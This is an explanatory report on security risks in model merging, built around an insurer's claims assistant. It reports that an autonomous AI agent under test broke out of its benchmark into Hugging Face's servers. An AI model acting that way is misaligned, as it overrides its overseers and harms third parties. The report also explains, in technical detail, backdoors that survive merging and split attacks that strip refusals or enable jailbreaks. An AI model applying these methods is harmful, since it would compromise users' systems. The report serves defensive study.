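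Attackers can also hide data in a model's weights. EvilModel, a 2021 paper, describes writing malware into the weights' least significant digits, where small changes barely affect the model's answers. A safetensors file could hold such weights, but loading it does not start the malware. A separate program has to extract the malware and run it. A backdoor needs no separate program because it is part of what the model learned, and no file format can remove it.

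### Services that open other people's models

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes its code, but someone has to open the pickle file first. Hugging Face has offered a service that converts the file and proposes the new version to the model's owner. In 2024, HiddenLayer researchers showed that a malicious file submitted for conversion could take control of the service. An attacker could then have proposed altered files for other people's models in the service's name, and the owners would have had little reason to be suspicious. OWASP lists this attack among its scenarios and warns that services that merge models in a shared environment have the same weakness.

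It is unclear how well the conversion service now separates one customer's job from another's. OWASP's 2025 guidance still recommended an automated scanner to monitor the service. A break-in at Hugging Face's own systems, which the company disclosed on 16 July 2026, began in a similar way, with a hostile file that its computers processed automatically, but the disclosure did not mention the conversion service.

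The malicious file in the July attack was a dataset rather than a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets, through a template in its configuration and a loader that accepted custom code. The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected passwords for other systems and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole operation, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

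Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Elastic, a security software company, reports from Hugging Face's later account that the only customer content the models reached was solutions to the challenges in ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software packages were clean. The harm to customers was therefore small, but an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have altered models that thousands of businesses use.

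A merging service would be an even better target than a converter, because it opens several strangers' models for each job and the customer usually sees only the finished weights. An attacker who controlled the service could add an extra task vector to a merge of four uncompromised models, and the customer could not detect it by inspecting the weights. Repeating the merge with the exact settings and comparing the results would expose the addition, but a customer who can do that doesn't need the service.

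The software that connects models to an application is shared in the same way. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how a security scanner led to the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026. LiteLLM's release process automatically downloaded a compromised version of the scanner, Trivy, and ran it in the same environment as every other step, so it had access to the passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

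PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. It gives the time from upload to removal as 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM gives 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would mean about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes but only 68,000 in 40 minutes, fewer than the malicious downloads alone. PyPI infers from this that 40 to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest.

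Estimates of the damage are less reliable. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the damage at 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. The number of pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads. Some pipelines may have shared a stored copy, but the figure probably includes many that could have received the malware but did not.

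### How reassuring is five in 3.27 million?

Malspark's result works out to one malicious repository in about 655,000. If the insurer picked seven repositories at random, the chance of getting at least one of the five malicious ones would be about 1 in 94,000, far below the 6.8% implied by an assumed 1% risk for each component. Faisal notes that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. All five malicious models were in that format, so one in 45,000 is a fairer rate for people who use it, though still very low.

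Malspark looked only for poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so those rates exclude backdoors in weights and the counterfeit Qwen2 models, which relied on Python code. There were 31 of those counterfeits, six times as many models as Malspark found. A single-day scan also misses whatever the hub has already deleted, and Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days before Malspark's scan.

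Counts of hostile models can also be too high. An earlier search by JFrog flagged about 100 models on the hub, but *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports the company's caution that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. Nguyen and colleagues' rate of roughly 1% also includes many files that no attacker made. Nobody has measured the true share of hostile repositories, but it is probably well below 1% and above Malspark's figure.

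The share of repositories is also a poor guide to what a business will download, because attackers imitate models that people are already looking for. The account that hid the trojan had set up 12 empty repositories named after models it expected other developers to release. The counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter had about 80 times as many downloads as Malspark's five models combined. However, attackers can inflate download counts, and many people who downloaded the counterfeit may never have run its program. Pluto Security estimates that the Qwen2 campaign, which had over 32,000 downloads, brought its operator's main wallet only about $5,000, which suggests that most of those downloads did not lead to a lasting infection.

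These discoveries were partly luck. Pluto Security found the first wave of Qwen2 counterfeits through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account, and JFrog learned so much about the ARTEX agent because the agent had stolen its own data. More careful attackers may well have escaped notice.

Even Malspark's rate is a concern for a service that regularly handles strangers' models. A service that opened 100,000 randomly chosen repositories would have about a 14% chance of opening at least one of the five repositories. An attacker who wanted to break into the service would submit a file directly rather than wait for it to pick one at random.

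Code in a single hostile file can access anything that the program loading it can access. The malware that JFrog found copied the passwords and keys stored in the settings of the program that loaded it, then searched for more that would give access to other systems on the same network. If the insurer's engineer merges models on a laptop that also holds the keys to the company's cloud account, a malicious adapter puts that account and every customer record in it at risk. On an isolated machine with no keys and no internet connection, there would be little for the same file to steal.

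## How can one poisoned model take over a merged model?

A model whose files run no hostile code can still carry a backdoor in its weights, and merging may pass that backdoor on to the combined model. Merging offers some protection because it shrinks each model's contribution, so backdoors that weren't designed for merging mostly stop working. But since 2024, researchers have designed backdoors that survive the shrinking. In their experiments, a single poisoned model could control the merged model's output on nearly every input that contained the trigger.

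### Why merging weakens a backdoor

With the usual merging coefficient of about 0.3, a weight that the attacker changed by 0.10 moves by only 0.03 in the merged model.

A backdoor at 30% strength usually works on far fewer than 30% of inputs, because a classifier chooses the category with the highest score. Suppose a road-sign model scores the correct category 6 points above "stop sign", and the trigger adds 10 points to "stop sign" at full strength. "Stop sign" then wins by 4 points. With a coefficient of 0.3, the trigger adds about 3 points, and the correct category still wins by 3. A real network's scores don't scale in exact proportion, but it has the same kind of threshold.

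In their 2024 work on BadMerging, Zhang and colleagues merged six image classifiers, each fine-tuned for a different task, after planting a backdoor in one of them. BadNets, a simple and widely studied backdoor, worked on every triggered image before merging and on 5% or fewer afterwards with each of the five merging methods they used. They reported that existing attacks succeed less than 20% of the time after merging, although one that tunes its trigger during training reached 28% in one of their tests.

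The unpoisoned models neither strengthen nor weaken a backdoor much, because task vectors for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions. Zhang and colleagues compared these directions on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite, and found an average of 0.042. The attacker's main obstacle is therefore the shrinking.

Scaling down contributions also protects a business only from the ones it scales down. In the claims assistant, the insurer scales down only the two fine-tuned models. An ordinary backdoor in the base or the adapter would therefore reach the merged model at full strength, though the other changes might still interfere with the backdoor.

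### A trigger that works at any strength

The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attacked have two halves. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the other does the same for the name of each category. The model chooses the category whose list is most similar to the picture's. Fine-tuning changes only the picture half, so "stop sign" has the same list in every contributor's model.

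The researchers found that as the attacker's coefficient rose from 0 to 1, the features of triggered pictures moved gradually from their normal position into the region that the model labels as the attacker's category. An ordinary backdoor is guaranteed to work only when the coefficient is 1. At 0.3, most triggered pictures are still outside the region.

BadMerging describes a backdoor attack designed to work whatever share of the merge the attacker's model receives. The attacker first searches for a trigger pattern that makes the base model, which contains no backdoor, choose the attacker's category, so the trigger works even when the attacker's share is close to zero. The attacker then trains a backdoor with the same trigger into the contributed model, so the trigger also works when the share is close to one. At shares in between, the merged model's features should fall between those of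 the two models, which both belong to the attacker's category. Some features still fall outside it because the boundaries between categories are curved, so the attacker also trains on blends of the two sets of features.

Each half of the method does poorly alone. The special trigger without a trained backdoor succeeded on 11% to 52% of pictures, depending on the merging method and the attacker's task. The backdoor with blended training but an ordinary trigger succeeded on at most 22%. The two halves together succeeded on 97% to almost 100%.

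The attacker didn't need to know the coefficient, the merging method or the other models, because the public base model was a good enough substitute for the rest of the merge. An accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor, since in a typical test the merged model classified 76.4% of ordinary pictures correctly, against 76.5% for a merge with no poisoned model.

The attack's success rate fell from 100% with two merged models to 92.5% with eight. Adding models diluted the poisoned model less than it might appear, because the merging method kept the poisoned model's coefficient at 0.3 regardless of how many models were merged. A plain average of eight models would have reduced it to 0.125.

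### Corrupting a task that someone else supplied

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between on-task attacks, which target the task the poisoned model was published for, and off-task attacks, which target a task that another contributor's model performs. In one of their off-task experiments, the attacker contributed a model that recognises everyday objects and animals, while an honest contributor supplied one that recognises German road signs. The merged model read road signs normally unless the trigger appeared on one, in which case it reported a stop sign 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the merging method.

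An off-task attack is possible because all the tasks in a merged model share one image encoder. If an attacker can push the features of pictures containing the trigger towards "stop sign", the attack also works on road signs, even when the attacker's own task has nothing to do with traffic. The attacker needed the name of the target category and five example pictures of it, but not the road-sign model or its training data. They used unrelated category names in place of the names of the other signs.

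The attack was slightly less reliable when the target category closely resembled many others. Its success rate ranged from 89% to 96% when the target was one car model in a task consisting entirely of cars.

A business that tests each model only on its advertised task would miss an off-task attack. No amount of testing the object recogniser on objects and animals would show how it affects the recognition of road signs. If the same holds for language models, the insurer could check the summarising model on hundreds of summaries and find nothing wrong, yet the model could still damage the assistant's answers about insurance cover once merged.

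### Backdoors that fit in an adapter

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with enough computing power to retrain a whole model. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, asked whether someone with less could get the same result by training only an adapter. Adapter training seemed inadequate at first. It cut BadMerging's on-task success from 99% to between 47% and 59%, and its off-task success from 98% to between 30% and 42%. It moved the weights less than a tenth as far from the base model as full training did, so little of the backdoor remained after merging shrank those changes.

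LoBAM amplifies the backdoor to offset the weakening caused by merging. The attacker trains a clean version and a poisoned version of the same model, then subtracts the clean version's weights from the poisoned version's. This cancels most of what both versions learned about the task and leaves mostly the backdoor. The attacker enlarges this difference and adds it to the clean version. If the attacker multiplies the difference by four and the merging coefficient is 0.3, the backdoor reaches the merged model at 1.2 times its original strength, while the useful part of the model shrinks as usual.

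The experiments fit this explanation. The attack's success levelled off once the amplification was roughly large enough to cancel a coefficient of 0.3. Amplifying the whole poisoned model, including its useful skills, brought the attack's success close to zero.

In most of their tests, Yin and colleagues restored the attack's success rate to about 98%. AdaMerging, a merging method that learns its coefficients instead of using a fixed value, held it to between 71% and 90%. The attacker can't amplify the weight changes without limit, because a model whose weights are unusually far from the base would stand out from the others.

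### From choosing a category to writing text

BadMerging and LoBAM attack classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so a small error can change the rest. If a merged model got each piece of the attacker's text right 95% of the time, it would produce a 20-piece text without errors only 36% of the time.

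*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as the first backdoor aimed at merged language models. The attack largely avoids the problem of long outputs by training the model to give a one-word answer, "merging", whenever a question contains the trigger, a rare word. The attacker trains the backdoor on several unrelated tasks so that it doesn't depend on any one of them, then isolates and amplifies it, much as in LoBAM. Further training gives the model the skill the attacker advertises.

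The researchers merged three models based on Meta's Llama-3-8B. One judged whether two sentences mean the same, the second whether a sentence answers a question, and the third whether a tweet is hateful. Only one was poisoned, but the backdoor worked on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs in all three tasks. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero in the same merge. The first backdoor's success rate was 93% to 97% in a merge of a mathematics model and a programming model, and 77% to 81% when the poisoned model was merged with two mathematics models that other people had published.

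Yuan and colleagues also varied the poisoned model's share of the merge. At a very low share, the backdoor mostly failed, but accuracy on the model's advertised skill also fell close to chance. A share of 0.2 was enough to give the backdoor a high success rate. A business therefore can't make the share small enough to disable the backdoor and still get the skill it wanted from the model.

### One backdoor in many adapters

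An attacker who poisons a single model depends on somebody choosing it. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can instead spread a backdoor through many models. The attacker trains one adapter that contains the backdoor, then merges it, without further training, into many useful adapters that other people have already shared. The merged adapters keep both their skills and the backdoor. The attacker can then republish them all, and each can attract people who want its particular skill.

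An earlier version of this work, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), showed that a poisoned adapter can remain useful. The researchers trained a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B to mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI. It did so in 85% of its answers, and it scored 0.194 on a programming test, compared with 0.198 for a clean adapter and 0.174 for the model without an adapter. Combining an attack with several skills is harder. *JailbreakLoRA*, another paper on adapters from sharing platforms, notes that the two aims tend to interfere with each other during training.

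If one backdoor has spread to many adapters, merging several of them could also undo the dilution. Suppose a business merges adapters from three different publishers, thinking this is safer, and all three contain the same backdoor. If each adapter has a coefficient of 0.3, the copies add up to 0.9 of the backdoor's original strength, so even an ordinary backdoor might survive.

### An attack that rehearses the merge

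*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiments on merged language models, testing an attack with six merging methods and more than 170 merged models. The attacker again contributes one model, without knowing the merging method, its settings or the other models. The first author, Jinghuai Zhang, also led the work on BadMerging.

Besides backdoors, the poisoned model makes three other attacks more likely to succeed, all of which people can attempt against any language model. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions planted in the text it is reading rather than the user's instructions. Jailbreaking gets a model to give harmful answers that it should refuse. System prompt extraction gets a model to reveal the hidden instructions that a business has given it.

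RogueMerge works by rehearsing the merge during training. At each step, it chooses a coefficient at random and builds an imitation of the merged model:

imitation weights = base weights + (random coefficient × attacker's task vector) + worst disturbance

The attacker does not know which honest models theirs will be merged with, so training uses a disturbance to the weights in their place. This disturbance is an estimate of the change, within a size limit, that would weaken the attack most. Training then adjusts the attacker's task vector so that the attack succeeds even with the disturbance applied. It also rewards good answers to ordinary questions, so the model stays useful.

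When the researchers trained with random disturbances instead, which are much easier to produce, system prompt extraction succeeded less than 30% of the time. Such training prepares the attack badly because random changes to a model's billions of weights almost never affect the particular combinations that the attack relies on. The honest models' task vectors are much larger than the disturbances in training, but they barely affect the attack because they point in unrelated directions, as Zhang and colleagues had found with image models.

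RogueMerge also trains against small variations in the attacker's prompts, so that the attack doesn't depend on exact wording. With one merging method, jailbreaking succeeded on 4% of prompts after ordinary training, 42% when rehearsed merges were added, and 76% when prompt variations were added as well.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four merging methods. The first figure in each cell is for in-domain prompts, which are new but of the kind the attacker trained on. The second is for prompts from other sources or tasks.

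| Threat | Clean merge | LoBAM | Merge Hijacking | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 42.3 / 44.4 | 43.3 / 42 | 48.3 / 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2 / 27 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 3.8 / 40.8 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 16.3 / 20.6 | 78 / 78.9 |

The backdoor result is the clearest, because the model nearly always produced the chosen web address when the trigger appeared. The jailbreaking result is also striking, because the merge included a model trained for safety. A clean merge complied with 2% of the in-domain prompts, and a poisoned one with 77.3%. On prompts from other sources, some written by experienced jailbreakers, the clean merge already failed 27% of the time, so the poisoned model added about 41 percentage points, compared with 75 on the in-domain prompts.

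RogueMerge was much less effective at prompt injection, raising the success rate by 13 to 19 percentage points over a clean merge and by only 3 to 5 over the best earlier attack. Zhang, He and colleagues explain that the model must carry out the planted instruction correctly for the attack to succeed, which a weak model often can't do. The success rate rose to 57% on Qwen-2.5-7B, a more capable model. Most of the test sets had 100 prompts, so a single result could be off by up to ten points, although averages over several tests are more reliable.

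A backdoor helps only people who know its trigger, but a poisoned model that weakens safety training makes well-known jailbreaks more likely to work for any user, including people who have never heard of the attacker.

Adding more models weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Jailbreaking success over all prompts fell from 88% to 63.8% as the merge grew to five tasks. The attack worked at every attacker's coefficient the researchers tried between 0.25 and 0.4. They consider coefficients as low as 0.1 rare, because a model would then contribute too little to its own task. But a plain average of ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1, and these experiments don't show how well the attack would work at that level.

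The poisoned models were also good at their advertised job. Merged models that included one scored 27% to 34% above the base model on ordinary tasks, compared with 21% to 27% for clean merges. The researchers attribute this to the rehearsed merges, which train a model to work well when merged with others as well as to attack them. A business that chose between models by their test scores after merging might therefore prefer the poisoned one.

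### Why did one attack score both 100% and 0%?

Yuan and colleagues reported a success rate of at least 92% for their Merge Hijacking backdoor, but it never worked in the RogueMerge tests, which used the same base model. Zhang, He and colleagues rebuilt the attack for those tests with its original settings, and found that adjusting them helped very little. The rebuilt backdoor worked on every triggered input before merging, so merging destroyed it.

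| | Yuan and colleagues' own tests | Rebuilt for RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
| Tasks in the merge | Three, all with short fixed answers | Four: following instructions, mathematics, several languages, medicine |
| Attacker's chosen output | The word "merging" | A web address |
| Training examples per task | 500 | 20,000 |
| Datasets used to isolate the backdoor | Four | One |
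| Success after merging | 92–100% | 0% |

The coefficients were nearly the same, about a third in one set of tests and 0.3 in the other, so dilution alone can't explain the gap. The attacker's chosen output probably matters more. A web address has several parts, and the test counted a success only if all of them were correct. Yuan and colleagues found that success fell as they lengthened the output, but they attributed this to their models' tendency to give short answers, whereas the models in the RogueMerge tests tended to give longer ones.

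The amount of training may also matter. A model trained on 20,000 examples has probably moved further from the base than one trained on 500, so it disturbs the others more when merged. This can't be the whole explanation either, since Merge Hijacking still succeeded 77% to 81% of the time alongside the published mathematics models. The number of datasets seems to matter less. When Yuan and colleagues isolated the backdoor with one dataset instead of four, success fell only to about 87%.

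Some of the numbers in *Merge Hijacking* look like copying errors. For one merging method, the success rates on the three tasks are identical to the first decimal place for two different base models, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. The success rates in a test with two poisoned models are also identical to the accuracy figures from a test of a defence. Neither problem affects the main results for Llama-3-8B, but they are a reason to treat the paper's numbers with some caution.

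There is also reason to be cautious about the zero, because researchers who propose a new attack benefit when older ones do badly and have less incentive to make those work well. Yuan and colleagues were in the same position when they reported that BadMerging scored zero against language models. Zhang, He and colleagues could have checked whether their rebuilt version was faithful by running it on the original three tasks, but they report no such run.

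The most likely explanation is that Merge Hijacking works under the conditions its designers chose but fails on longer outputs and more heavily trained models unless someone adapts it. More important for a business, the two teams agree that a backdoor planted by ordinary training worked every time before the merge and never afterwards. They also agree that a backdoor designed for merging can survive it, but only one team has evidence that it can do so almost every time on longer outputs.

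### When one of the partners is dishonest

When companies pool their privately trained models by merging the weights, one of them could secretly plant a backdoor, Zhang and colleagues warn. The technique is the same as for a stranger who uploads a poisoned model to a model hub, but a partner has some advantages. Partners will probably agree on the merging method and coefficients beforehand, so a dishonest one wouldn't have to prepare for every possibility. The others can't ask to see its training data, because they chose this arrangement to keep their data private. However, they know who their partners are and can take them to court, which is difficult with an anonymous account.

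A jointly built model like FlexOlmo keeps each partner's contribution as a separate expert instead of averaging the experts' weights together, so a backdoor in one expert wouldn't have to survive dilution. A dishonest partner would also supply the router entry that helps determine which text reaches its expert. The other partners could still remove the expert if they became suspicious. These consequences follow from FlexOlmo's design, but the attacks described here were tested only on weight merges.

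A dishonest partner may want the others' data more than control of the merged model. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues) describes the case where this partner carries out the merge. By merging a specially trained model with someone else's, the partner can extract chosen people's personal details from the other model, even though its developers had trained it to behave safely. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Zhenyuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the danger can also come from a contributor, whose unsafe model can compromise the privacy of all the other models in the merge.

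Both attacks defeat the purpose of sharing weights instead of records. The insurer could face the same danger without any partners if it fine-tuned a model on its customers' claims and merged it with a stranger's model from a hub. The merge might expose those customers to anyone who can query the merged model.

### How far the laboratory results apply

In all these experiments, the researchers made the poisoned model and merged it themselves. A success rate of 100% therefore means that the attack works once a business has merged the model, and doesn't account for how likely the business is to choose that model.

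The attacks also need models that share a base, as weight merging normally does, but the match need not be exact. Zhang, He and colleagues built a poisoned model from the original Llama-3 and merged it with models built on a version that other developers had trained further on astronomy. The backdoor still worked 84.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% when the bases matched. An attacker who guesses the right family of models may therefore succeed without knowing the exact version. The language models in these tests were mostly small, with seven or eight billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Yin and colleagues built their attack for the largest of the three image models commonly used for merging, and it worked about as well on the smaller ones.

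Each of these attacks puts all the harm into one model, whereas other attacks divide it among several models that are each safe alone. The defences the researchers tried mostly failed to stop the attacks or made the merged model less useful.

None of these papers documents an attack on a real merged model. The hostile models that security companies found on Hugging Face in 2026 relied on programs, chat templates and hidden data. These methods take less skill to prepare and give an attacker control of a computer straight away, so they probably suit most criminals better than a backdoor that depends on which models a stranger chooses to merge. Cost would not deter a determined attacker, though, since RogueMerge trained its models on two workstation graphics cards.

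The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Malware in a model's files connects to the internet, steals passwords or slows down a server, and security companies look for those signs. A backdoor in merged weights does nothing until the trigger appears, and then it produces an answer that looks like an ordinary language model mistake. If an insurer's assistant put the wrong telephone number in a letter to a customer, the staff would probably correct it and carry on.

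## Can models that are safe alone become unsafe once merged?

Attacks such as BadMerging and RogueMerge put all the harm into one poisoned model, so a business could in principle catch them by examining each model before merging it. Since 2025, researchers have built attacks that leave much less to find before the merge, because each model seems safe alone and the harm appears only when somebody adds the weights together. Merging can also accidentally damage safety training.

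### How two hidden changes can cancel

A toy model with two weights shows how two safe models can average to an unsafe one. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request whenever its refusal score is at least 0.5, and the score depends on how far each weight has moved from the base model:

refusal score = 1 + change in first weight + (size of change in second weight ÷ 3)

The size of a change ignores its sign, so +3 and −3 both count as 3.

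| Toy model | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Refusal score | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Model A | −1 | +3 | 1 | Refuses |
| Model B | −1 | −3 | 1 | Refuses |
| Average of A and B | −1 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

In each model, the first change removes the refusals and the second restores them. The first change is the same in both models, so averaging preserves it. The second changes are opposites, so they cancel, which leaves the merged model with (−1, 0) and no refusals.

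This works only because the score treats +3 and −3 alike. If the score changed in proportion to each weight, the merged model's score would be the average of the two original scores, and merging two models that refuse would always produce a model that refuses. Real neural networks don't behave this way because they apply other steps between their multiplications, such as turning every negative number into zero. Good behaviour in two models therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in their average.

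A reviewer could easily spot the −1 that both toy models share. Fine-tuning a real model slightly changes billions of weights, so a harmful change shared by two real models is much harder to spot.

### A backdoor that appears only after merging

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to backdoors with an attack they called MergeBackdoor. The attacker prepares several models as a set, each harmless alone, and the trigger works only after somebody merges them. Earlier attacks instead relied on a single harmful model to compromise the merged one.

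The tests covered three types of model (image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models) and 12 datasets, which included road signs, satellite pictures and film reviews. Before merging, the attack success rate was no better than chance. For an image classifier with ten equally common categories, this means that about one in ten pictures containing the trigger is assigned to the attacker's category. After merging, the success rate was nearly 100%.

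The backdoor survived all four merging methods the researchers tried, and it also worked in merges of more than two models. Changing the merging settings helped little, because the settings that kept the merged model accurate also preserved the backdoor.

Backdoor detectors failed to flag the models before merging, even when the researchers gave the detectors the most information about the attack. Each model's share of the backdoor does nothing alone, so a detector that looks for hidden behaviour has little to find. The merged model contains a working backdoor, but ordinary tests would still miss it.

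### Refusals that disappear in the merge

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack on the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. The attacker hides one change in each of two models, and together the changes undo that training. The attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks the merged model for something harmful will probably get it.

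Li and colleagues tested this on a pair of models from each of three families, using 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful response.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
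| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Merge of the altered models | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Merging the original models did no harm, whereas merging the altered ones removed most of their refusals. But some of the altered models were already less safe than the originals before merging. Altering the first Llama 2 model raised its harmful responses from about 16 to about 137, and two others also became worse by more than 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues call the altered models comparable in safety to the originals, but that fairly describes only three of the six. The two altered Mistral models look comparable mainly because the original Mistral models already complied with more than a fifth of the requests.

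The alterations also lowered each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. A careful buyer who compared the models with others from the same family might notice both problems, but might attribute them to clumsy fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless.

The merged results are close to a best case for the attacker. Where Li and colleagues don't specify the merging settings, they used the combination that produced the most harmful responses, but in practice the victim chooses the settings. The attack works best when the two models have equal weight. The Mistral merge gave harmful responses to 84.8% of requests with a 60/40 split and 46.9% with a 90/10 split. The toy model shows the same pattern. A 60/40 split leaves the second change at 0.6 and the refusal score at 0.2, so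 the model complies. A 90/10 split leaves them at 2.4 and 0.8, so it refuses.

Smaller merging coefficients also weaken the attack. At 0.2 each, the Llama 3 merge gave harmful responses to 20% of requests. The attack became much more effective once the coefficients reached about 0.3 each, which is the usual value, and it was strongest in a plain average, at 0.5 each. A business that follows common practice could therefore choose coefficients at which the attack works well, or even those at which it works best.

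Li and colleagues also tried a merging method that uses safety data to choose the coefficients. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two altered models. They count this as a failure because the merge wasn't balanced, although the method largely kept the two hidden changes apart.

### Adapters that a publisher recommends together

Splitting an attack between adapters may be more practical, because they are small and people often combine them. *Colluding LoRA* (2026), by Sihao Ding, describes adapters that look harmless and useful separately but suppress refusals when a user loads them together, so the combined model complies with plainly worded harmful requests. Ding reports high attack success rates on several open models.

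Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a catalogue of language model vulnerabilities, lists three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In its example, one adapter changes the style of a text and the other improves mathematics. With either adapter alone, the model does the advertised job and refuses harmful requests. Scanners that examine one adapter at a time therefore pass both.

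The insurer in the running example uses only one adapter. If it wanted a second, say for replies in plain English, a publisher could offer the two as a matching pair. The insurer's engineers might test each adapter thoroughly and, because both passed, add them to the merged weights without testing the result.

### Would anyone choose both halves?

MergeBackdoor, TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA all require the victim to choose at least two of the attacker's components. Suppose ten adapters suit the insurer's purpose, an attacker published two of them, and the insurer picks two at random. Only one of the 45 possible pairs contains both of the attacker's adapters, so the attack has about a 2% chance of succeeding. An attack that needs only one poisoned adapter would succeed with 17 of the 45 pairs, or 38%.

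However, people rarely choose components at random. Promptfoo points out that a publisher can recommend using the adapters together in their model cards, the descriptions published with models on a hub. If the insurer picked its first adapter at random and then followed any recommendation in its model card, the attacker's chance would rise from 2% to 20%. The recommendation would not look suspicious, since honest publishers also design adapters to work together.

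An attacker can also publish more components, much as LoRATK puts one backdoor into many adapters. Liu and colleagues call those adapters "infectious" because people download them for their useful skills. If the halves of a split attack could spread the same way, a business might download both without any recommendation, but LoRATK spread only complete backdoors.

A hub can't test every combination of its adapters, because the number of combinations grows too quickly, but it could also use publishers' recommendations to choose which sets to test. Promptfoo advises starting with the recommended sets. An attacker could respond by publishing the two halves of a malicious pair under different names and recommending them together in a forum or tutorial, which the hub's scanner wouldn't check.

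Splitting the attack across models is useful mainly against businesses that test each component but not the merged model. Against a business that does no checks, a single poisoned model would work with less effort. Testing the merged model should catch TrojanMerge, since a model that gives harmful responses to more than 70% of plain requests would fail even a basic safety test. The same test should catch Colluding LoRA but would probably miss MergeBackdoor.

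### When one outside component is enough

Two other attacks stay hidden until someone combines components, but they require the victim to accept only one component from the attacker. The first targets a step that often comes before merging. Models from different families split text into different pieces, called tokens, so a developer combining them may first copy the missing tokens from one model, the donor, into the other, the base.

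A language model stores a list of numbers for each piece of text. These numbers mean different things in different models, so the developer's software can't copy them from one model to another. Instead, the software describes the new piece as a mixture of pieces that both models know, then combines the base model's numbers for those pieces in the same proportions. For instance, "policyholder" might be mostly "policy" with some "owner".

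Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, found that the same mixture can be harmless in the donor model but powerful in the base model. For example, the donor might store "red" as (1, 0) and "blue" as (−1, 0), so adding them gives (0, 0), which has no effect. If the base stores "red" as (2, 1) and "blue" as (1, 2), adding them gives (3, 3), a strong signal.

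The attacker adds one such piece, with its list of numbers, to the donor's tokenizer and changes nothing else in the donor. The donor almost never produces the piece, but the base often does after the transplant. The researchers showed this for 65 pairs of donor and base. One small Gemma model could be the donor in attacks on 13 bases from five families, with a different added piece for each base.

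An attacker could use the piece of text to make a service unusable, put embarrassing words into a company's replies, or secretly mark the model. Merging the infected base model with a clean copy left the planted numbers unchanged. Further fine-tuning suppressed the text mainly on prompts that resembled the new training data, so the problem might disappear in a business's own tests but return when customers asked about something else. Still, anyone who tried a wide range of prompts on the finished model would probably notice the repeated text.

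The claims assistant isn't exposed to this attack for now, because its two fine-tuned models share a base model and a tokenizer. Merging in a model from another family would expose the insurer to it.

The second attack targets groups that train an adapter jointly. In some federated systems, each participant sends the coordinator the two thin tables that make up an adapter, and the coordinator checks and averages each table separately. But only the product of the tables changes the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one participant can send two tables that each look normal but have a harmful product.

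In the smallest possible case, each table holds two numbers and the tables' product is a single number. An honest participant sends (1, −1) and (1, 1), whose product is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which leaves the model unchanged. An attacker sends (1, 1) and (1, 1), whose product is 2, which changes the model. All the entries have the same magnitude, so a coordinator that looks only for unusually large entries would accept both submissions.

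Joint training takes many rounds, so the attacker can push the model a little further each time while staying within the normal range. In tests on Llama models, ChatGLM and GPT-2, the attack made their answers less accurate and more biased. BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer, fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on a Llama model with 13 billion weights, and factual errors increased by 833% on a smaller one.

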